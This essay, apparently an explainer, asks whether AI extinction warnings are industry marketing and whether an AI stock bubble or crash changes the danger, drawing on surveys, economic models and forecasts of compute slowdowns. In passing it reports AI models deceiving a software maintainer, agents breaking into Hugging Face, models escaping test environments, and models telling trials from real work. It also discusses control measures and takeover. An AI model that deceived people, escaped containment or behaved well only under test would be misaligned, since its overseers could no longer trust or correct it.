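The prediction about timing fails because the warnings began long before the current AI investment boom. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the runaway self-improvement that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in 1998 and published a book on its dangers in 2014. An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy brought similar fears to a wide public in 2000.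 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), published two years before ChatGPT's release, argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching the human level.

Ball mentions some of this history himself, including Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which fits poorly with the claim that the industry imposed the story. His better claim is that the industry capitalised on a story that already existed. Seymour adds that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. The industry didn't invent the warnings, and part of it grew out of them, but a company can still make commercial use of an old and sincere belief.

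The prediction about who gives the warnings also fits the evidence poorly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, and he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Vinsel's idea could explain some outsiders' warnings as repetitions of the industry's boasts, but Turing and Good gave theirs before there was an AI industry.

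One test of whether an insider's warning is marketing is how much money the insider could lose by giving it. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would rise if his posts worked as advertising for the whole industry but fall if the public believed him and demanded a halt. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Many of them presumably own shares as well.

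Hubinger wrote his post about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The marketing theory easily explains why he would call AI powerful, but not why he would add that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence. A company that wanted to look like the only safe guardian would have left out that admission.

All this is evidence that the speakers are sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Ball points out that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. As Marcus also complained, knowing how to build neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on how species go extinct.

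### What the companies ask for

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and published proposals for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises them as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each step.

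David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. In September, Sacks had already told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability to discipline them than have the government approve models.

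His charge is economically plausible. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half at a start-up with $40 million. A compulsory wait could also protect today's leaders from a rival about to overtake them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as having disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Restrictions in either area could hurt Anthropic's cheaper competitors.

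Other parts of the plan seem odd for a monopolist to want. The wait most burdens the companies with the strongest models, because those models are the most useful for building the next ones. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself. Officials with the power to block training could also use it against Anthropic. But a company can easily ask for strict rules in an essay and still fight the details when a legislature takes up the bill. A record of private lobbying would be better evidence about motives than any public proposal.

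Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the danger could be real, since one rule can protect both the public and a company's market share. Some people who don't share Sacks's view that the fears are overblown also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. If financial interest refuted a claim, it would refute Nvidia's reassurances as well as the warnings, since Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

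### Whether fear sells

Whether warnings of extinction work as marketing probably depends on the audience. Investors may hear a warning as a statement about capability. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risks and its share sale still raised a record sum, so the warning clearly didn't scare many of them off. That doesn't show that it attracted anyone, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Swoboda and colleagues examine the wider claim that extinction talk drives investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the talk caused it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and fast, well-funded development then worried people. That would also explain Marcus's observation that billions of dollars arrive whenever people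 raise alarms.

AI companies seem to need to reassure ordinary customers rather than frighten them. Serazio, who calls AI deeply unpopular, studied more than seventy television commercials for it and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. When AI companies pay for marketing, they try to make the product seem friendly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they use fear to sell it, at least outside the market for shares.

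The pitch to investors is also limited, because it works only on people who believe that AI will be powerful but discount the warning that it could kill everyone. Someone who believed both would want the government to shut the company down.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The remaining accusation is that the warnings are a distraction. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If the editors were right, people should talk about something else, but the warnings could still be true. Distraction would be a serious harm, though, and researchers have tested it more directly than any other part of the marketing theory.

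Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument from its popular versions. Its first premise is that extinction talk has four effects: more hype and investment, a policy debate dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

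Swoboda and colleagues find the causal step weak throughout. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing risks down. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be strange if those risks were a selling point. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as a general rule, since attention isn't always zero-sum. They concede that some trade-offs are likely, because cleaning biased training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction.

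Their evidence on law and public attention is mostly from 2023 and 2024, well before Coxon's posts, and they often show only that a link is unproven, not that it is absent. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By the standard set out above, that affiliation is a reason to check their reasoning, which is easy to do.

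Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the texts consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

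| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons.

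If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but they mostly rose or stayed the same. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and wasn't reproduced in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The simple version of the distraction theory therefore looks wrong for members of the public, although reading a few headlines on one day is much less exposure than a month of news about Coxon.

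The experiments provide little evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can give high ratings to both deepfakes and extinction without trading one off against the other, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget. A literature review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the distraction of individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Committee calendars and grant records from before and after September 2026 would be better evidence of those effects than another survey.

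## The argument that a bubble says little about danger

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, while the danger from an AI system depends on what it can do, who uses it and whether anyone can stop it. People who reject the bubble argument think share prices are a poor guide to that danger, and many of them accept that AI is a bubble.

Kelsey Piper made this case in a Vox newsletter in August 2024, when commentators were calling generative AI a bust. Model releases were late, popular products were slow to appear, and free open-source models made it harder to charge for proprietary ones. Piper thought a bust was plausible, because the next round of very expensive models might not solve the problems that would justify their cost. But her reasons for worrying about AI predated the boom. She saw nothing to stop machines from reasoning as well as people, and much faster. She argued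 that companies would keep trying to build such machines because they would be enormously valuable, and that nobody knew how to supervise them. She wrote that if a company promises a dangerously powerful system and fails to deliver it, people should be glad of the extra time.

Anyone who stopped worrying about AI in August 2024 because it looked like a bad investment was wrong about what it would soon be able to do. Autonomous coding agents and the model that deceived a software maintainer both arrived within the next two years.

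### What the owners keep

New technologies usually benefit the public more than their investors. Coy (2025), in *Who Cares If AI Is a Bubble?*, quotes Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, who says that society's rate of return on a new technology is usually two or three times the investors' rate. Coy gives the example of American car companies. There were more than 100 a century ago, and most lost their investors' money.

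How much of the value companies keep depends heavily on competition. In Cournot competition, the standard economic model of a market with a few sellers, each company decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. If the companies have equal costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, *n* companies together keep 2/(*n* + 2) of the total benefit, and customers get the rest.

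| Number of sellers | Share of the benefit the sellers keep | Industry profit (monopoly = 100) | Total benefit to society (monopoly = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 40% | 75 | 125 |
| 10 | 17% | 33 | 132 |

The technology is equally capable in every row. With ten sellers instead of one, it produces about a third more benefit, but the industry's profits fall by two thirds. The ten companies split those profits, so an investor who paid for a future monopolist would own a company earning about 3% of what they expected.

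Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the same economic model to make a hopeful point in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If only about three companies can afford to build the best AI, he argued, competition won't push their margins to zero. That model leaves out the cost of training, so Amodei also gave a simplified example that includes it. Suppose an AI model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. It has earned back its training cost three times over. But the company is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion this year. Patel objected that the company can't skip the next model, because without the best one its margins would disappear within months. On this account, an AI company could lose a lot of money because the technology is improving quickly.

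Share prices also leave out any harm that the owners don't have to pay for. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the developer's shares should fall by what the company expects to lose from lawsuits, fines and departing customers. The harm to patients affects the price only through those losses.

### How to be right about AI and go bankrupt

An investor can be right about the technology and still lose everything by being a year early. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) covers the part of the interview where Amodei describes this risk. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would take it to $1 trillion. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company expecting that growth would have to order the computing power now, and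 Amodei estimated this would commit it to $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to just $250 billion.

Amodei was much more certain about the technology than about the revenue. He gave roughly even odds that his "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least 95% that it would exist within ten. But he thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two after that, or possibly even five. Patel replied that Anthropic was spending like a company that expected those trillions to be ten years away. Amodei said he found it hard to imagine them not arriving before 2030.

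If the AI geniuses arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that bought enough computing power for a 2027 arrival goes bankrupt. For someone who worries about losing control of such systems, the delay means one more year to prepare.

In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives more reasons why AI investments can fail while AI progresses. One is that investors can't buy a share in "AI being a big deal", only chips, data centers and companies, whose prices follow AI progress only loosely. He thinks the stock market overreacted to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which introduced a way to improve models by giving them more computing power while they work on an answer.

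Some of the bets are also incompatible. Leicht sees investors betting both that a few countries will run AI for the whole world and that every country will need its own data centers. If the developers of AI models capture most of the revenue, the companies that build products on those models will suffer, and vice versa.

To see how this could produce a bubble, suppose AI is certain to generate $100 billion in profits, and either the model developers or the product companies will get all of it. If each side's investors think their side has an 80% chance of winning, they will pay $80 billion for the developers and $80 billion for the product companies. Together they will have paid $160 billion for $100 billion in profits, even though they are all right about how valuable AI will be. But exclusive bets don't have to produce a bubble. If each side were priced at $50 billion, one would double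 and the other would go to zero, and an investor who owned both would lose nothing. Leicht accepts that money leaving the losers might move to other AI companies.

Leicht also points out that AI companies depend on governments, which have relaxed licensing and energy rules for them and are among their most important customers. A political shift could therefore bring down their share prices even if the models kept improving. He expects AI progress to continue after a crash and worries more about its effect on AI policy.

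### How far a bubble should move an estimate

A bubble should still count as some evidence against danger, because if AI is weak, it will probably disappoint investors and is also less likely to be dangerous.

Someone might put the probability of grave danger from AI at 20%, and think a bubble has a 60% chance of occurring if the danger is real and a 75% chance if it isn't. If we imagine 1,000 worlds that fit these beliefs, they would divide as follows.

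| | Bubble | No bubble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No grave danger | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

If this person becomes certain that AI is a bubble, only the 720 worlds in the first column remain. The danger is real in 120 of them, so the estimate falls from 20% to about 17%.

Many people who use the bubble argument want it to lower the probability of danger much more, for example from 20% to 5%. The odds of danger would then have to fall from 1:4 to 1:19, so a bubble must be 4.75 times as likely without the danger as with it. If the probability of a bubble is 75% without the danger, it can be only about 16% with it. This means investors would rarely overpay for a technology powerful enough to be dangerous, which is hard to believe because competition, bad timing and incompatible bets can all ruin people who invest in a powerful technology.

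Few people are certain that AI is a bubble. Even Lamont, after changing his mind, puts the probability at only 70%. The person in the example already expected a bubble in 720 worlds out of 1,000, or 72%. If they adopt Lamont's figure, their estimate of the danger rises very slightly, from 20% to 20.2%, because they now think a bubble is a little less likely.

Lamont's change of mind should matter more to someone who had thought a bubble unlikely. Suppose they had put the probability that the danger is real at 20%, and the probability of a bubble at 20% if it is real and 25% if it isn't, which makes a bubble 24% likely overall. If they then raise the probability of a bubble to 70%, their estimate of the danger falls from 20% to 18%.

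The table also shows that even people who are optimistic about the technology can infer little about danger from the boom. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* argues that the industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025 signaled that it had already seen something real. That is a reasonable inference about whether AI works. But in the example, even proof that there is no bubble would raise the estimate of danger only from 20% to 29%, and heavy spending is far from proof.

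### When a crash would be better evidence

One reply is that the example understates the connection, because a single event could both burst the bubble and reduce the danger. If AI stopped improving, companies that had borrowed to build the next models would struggle to repay their debts, and dangerous models would be further off.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that progress stalls, and the danger is 5% if it does and 30% if it doesn't, which again averages 20%. A bubble is 90% likely if progress stalls and 60% likely if it continues. Learning that AI is a bubble then raises the probability of a stall from 40% to 50% and lowers the danger from 20% to 17.5%. Even if a stall always came with a bubble and continued progress did so only half the time, the danger would fall to just under 16%. The shared cause is a good reason to lower the estimate, but not by much more than in the first example.

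Learning that progress has stalled, by contrast, takes the estimate straight to 5%. So the cause of a crash matters more than its size. People should worry less about the near future if AI shares collapsed after several new models in a row had failed to beat their predecessors, but about as much as before if the shares collapsed because interest rates had risen. Even a stall would postpone some of the danger instead of removing it. Marcus himself expects superintelligence eventually, though Piper reports that he thinks it will require a new approach.

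Another objection is that a boom built on false forecasts gives people a reason to doubt the forecasters, some of whom have also warned about AI's dangers. Suppose the person in our example would put the danger at 10% on their own but went up to 20% because experts were worried, which means they gave the experts' warnings a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the failed boom makes them give the warnings half as much weight, the ratio drops to 1.5 (the square root of 2.25, since likelihood ratios multiply) and their estimate drops to 14%. If they stop listening to the experts altogether, their estimate returns to 10%. Adding the effect of the bubble from the first example lowers these estimates to about 12% and 8%.

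The loss of trust can therefore lower the estimate more than the bubble itself does. At worst, the two together cut the estimate by more than half, which still leaves it above 5%. How much trust a person should withdraw depends on what the forecasters got wrong. Leicht writes that most experts on advanced AI earned their credibility by predicting that the technology would improve faster than others expected. Someone can be good at forecasting the technology and bad at forecasting revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions in 2021 for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that he was "eerily accurate" about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society.

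If Kokotajlo's record is typical, disappointing profits are a stronger reason to distrust predictions about AI's economic effects than predictions about its capabilities. Leicht thinks the AI companies have the most credibility to lose because they made the most optimistic predictions on the most public platforms. Someone who took their 20% estimate from chief executives should therefore revise it the most.

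### A sceptical case that needs no bubble

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are sceptical of the warnings for reasons unrelated to share prices. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations then have to reorganise around it. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI system that improved its own design would still face these delays, because their causes lie outside the system.

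Their essay attracted new readers in 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor tell these readers that they may have misunderstood the argument. They predict slow effects even if the technology improves quickly, so neither a bad product nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them. They add that their economic argument is largely separate from their argument about safety, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Two of the best-known sceptics thus reject the inference that AI will be safe because its products have been disappointing.

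Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations can keep AI systems under control. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it in use, limit its access to what the task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. It also won't trust a system with important decisions until the system has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned, long before anyone puts a machine like that in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and they point out that better AI also helps people detect it.

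They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 supports some of this argument, since an alert person outside the system stopped the worst attack. But the supposedly low-stakes setting involved real people. And if newer models can tell a trial from real work, their good behaviour in trials is a weaker reason to trust them with more responsibility. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a more general criticism, arguing that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't mean AI resembles earlier technologies.

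In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept an important limit to the argument from slow adoption. The paper replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs and economic growth but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions. They answer that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers this week. The delays that keep AI companies' revenue down therefore don't protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids than restrict AI models, since in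 their view similar models become freely available within a few months anyway.

### Whether uncertainty is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that people should take the danger seriously even if they cannot decide whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the people issuing the warnings are right. He is confident that a given nuclear reactor has less than a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. Extinction would be far worse than a reactor accident, so he thinks society could ignore the risk only if it were extremely confident that extinction would not happen, with perhaps a one in a million chance of being wrong.

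Chappell doesn't think anyone is entitled to that much confidence. There are several reasonable ways to estimate the risk, some give high numbers, and a person who doesn't know which is best should give each some weight. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is one in 10,000 and 10% confident that it is one in ten. Their overall estimate is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure, which they think is probably wrong. If an objection persuades them to halve their confidence in that figure, the estimate is still about 0.5%. To get near 0.1%, they have to be 99% sure that the higher figure is wrong.

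Chappell leans towards a 1% risk of existential catastrophe this century from all causes, and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, though he admits the numbers are basically made up. He can imagine an argument that would take him from 1% to 0.1%, but none that would persuade him there was nothing to worry about. A bubble is much weaker evidence than that argument would be. Even if the whole 1% came from AI, the likelihoods in the first example would lower it only to 0.8%.

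Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of reasoning. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but for AI catastrophe we have neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. Estimates differ by factors of ten or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base policy on them. Their objection applies to the 20% in the example as much as to Chappell's 1%. It weakens the point about bubbles less, because the likelihood ratio is the same whatever estimate a person starts from.

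They also argue that costly precautions can backfire, which makes it harder to justify a particular law just by showing that the risk isn't zero. Chappell doesn't argue for a particular law. He wants society to spend something on studying and reducing the risk, but rejects devoting nearly everything to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also support more research on AI risks, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would be useful whichever view of AI is right. They oppose measures such as licences for building powerful models because they expect these to concentrate the industry in a few companies and leave everyone else more exposed if one of those companies fails.

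## The argument that the boom and its collapse change the danger

A bubble can also change the danger itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. A boom gives developers more money and more reasons to hurry, and a crash could take away both.

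### What the boom does

A company can raise more money by selling new shares when they are overpriced. If investors pay $44 for a share worth $18, selling ten million new shares raises $440 million instead of $180 million. The company can spend the extra $260 million on chips, which allow bigger training runs and more experiments, so it reaches each level of capability sooner.

Some of the money pays for safety research, but probably not much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 4% for all other research, including safety, and most of the rest for customers. If this split were typical, each extra hour of computing for other research would come with 16 hours for capability research.

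Investors also want results by a certain date. A company that borrows to build a data center has to repay or refinance the loan within a few years, and one about to sell shares wants its newest model to look impressive. Both have a reason to skip a slow safety test. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety.

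Investors don't always punish caution, though. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. The rise may have had other causes, but shareholders didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

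The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the companies are reckless more because of their beliefs than because of their investors. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be enough. But he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

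Newport's example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. He says that OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test, so it took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge.

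If Newport is right, AI companies are more dangerous because they believe in something that isn't going to happen, and so take more risks than they would if they were better informed. He allows that OpenAI's hopes of an IPO may have added to the pressure, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he blames the companies' futurist ideas. If those ideas are to blame, a crash would make the companies poorer but not more careful, unless it also changed who ran them.

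One reader replied that models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments, which would suggest that the problem isn't confined to two eccentric companies. Newport also expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", a forecast that depends on his view of what AI can do. He dismisses self-improving AI as a trope from the 1960s, but METR judged in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

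Governments have their own reasons to keep the boom going. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank warned that the United States might already be in recession without the technology industry's AI spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. The article also cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares. Even an honest politician who took the warnings seriously might hesitate to halt large training runs by law, because doing so would risk a recession and shrink voters' savings, and nobody would see any catastrophe it prevented.

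### The bubble as the real threat

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project in spring 2026, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues that politicians are preparing for the wrong crisis. He calls the US economy an enormous unhedged bet on rapid AI transformation. The eight most valuable US companies, all heavily exposed to AI, make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500. They fund a growing share of their spending with debt, much of it from lightly regulated private lenders. The Trump administration has removed rules that kept workers' retirement savings away from private fund managers.

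Scherer's best point is that many of the loans behind data centers fall due within the next few years, so a borrower can be right about AI and still default, like the company in Amodei's example that buys computing power a year too early. Scherer concludes that a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run, and that it will be much worse if AI doesn't.

Gita Gopinath, the former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimates that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth and $15 trillion of foreign investors' wealth, according to the Bulletin.

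Scherer needs a second argument, about the technology, to show that the bubble is the real threat *instead of* the apocalypse. Like McNamee, he thinks that language models will always make errors, and he adds that AI agents are just linked language models that often amplify those errors. He cites the study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. That study tested tools from early 2025, and the two 2026 studies of programmers found large gains in output, though much smaller gains in finished software.

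The financial argument doesn't depend on the technological one, because the loans fall due on the same dates whether or not AI is dangerous. If a crash can come before a real AI revolution, the United States could suffer both.

Scherer also thinks that talk of transformation distracts politicians from the debt. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs, a figure that came mainly from ChatGPT. The example is embarrassing, but governments could address both problems at once, with financial regulators limiting risky lending to data centers while other officials test AI models.

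### How much time a crash would buy

A crash could reduce the danger by slowing AI development, but share prices can fall a long way without a similar cut in computing power. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that most of the companies investing in AI can afford to lose a lot of money, and that Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's shares lets him keep investing if he wants to. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on their backers' willingness to keep funding them, but Leicht thinks that most of the money for the next few years of computing is already committed.

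Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

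In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies make algorithms more efficient by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. The researchers treat both as constants, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

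For example, a system that can do a day's work must double its time horizon a little over four times before it can do a month's work (about 20 working days). At the old rate this takes two and a half years, and at half the rate it takes five. If compute stopped growing, progress would fade gradually, because companies could still run experiments on the chips they had.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The model then predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It predicts 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies, because more of the progress towards a harder milestone has to happen after the slowdown begins. A crash could slow compute growth earlier and more sharply.

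The researchers tested the theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose about as the theory predicts over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Two families aren't many, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

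Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress, which rules out a runaway loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected extra investment in algorithms to make up for part of any compute shortage, and expected AI to automate much of the research once time horizons reached tens of hours. But in a crash, companies would also have less money for algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues note that their equation still holds if labour and compute slow down together.

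The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes the feedback loop in its forecasts. Lifland (2026) uses those forecasts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effects of Anthropic's six-week delay and Amodei's proposed waiting periods.

| What changes | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
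| Developers wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research (Lifland) | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Developers wait 60–90 days (Lifland) | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| Companies limit capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |
| OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 (Whitfill and colleagues) | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years |

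The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods are weak for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and explain that researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

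A crash that only delayed a training run would hardly matter. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company in their example would have to cut capability research by about three-quarters, from 64% of its compute to 15%. They think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use that time to agree on something more durable.

The last row of the table describes a much larger and longer slowdown than the others, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to. But they rest on opposite assumptions about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. A long slump could delay progress by several years if compute remains the bottleneck, but if AI takes over the research, a crash would have to come soon and be severe to delay it by even one year.

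### Cheap chips and fewer companies

A crash would leave the chips intact, and someone would buy them. Transformer suggests that well-funded companies could buy computing power at a small fraction of its original price and perhaps speed up their research. If a company's research budget falls by half while the price of computing falls by 60%, it can afford 25% more computing than before. But the industry's total computing power would stop growing if nobody bought new chips. Transformer expects a crash to delay advanced AI overall.

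Remmelt (2025) shares the worry about cheap computing in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, published on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. A reader had pointed out that a slump would hurt cloud companies most, because AI developers can cut their training budgets at short notice while a data center that serves customers needs years to pay for itself. Remmelt replied that the chips would stay useful for at least three years, and that the remaining researchers, no longer pressed by investors to release products, might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

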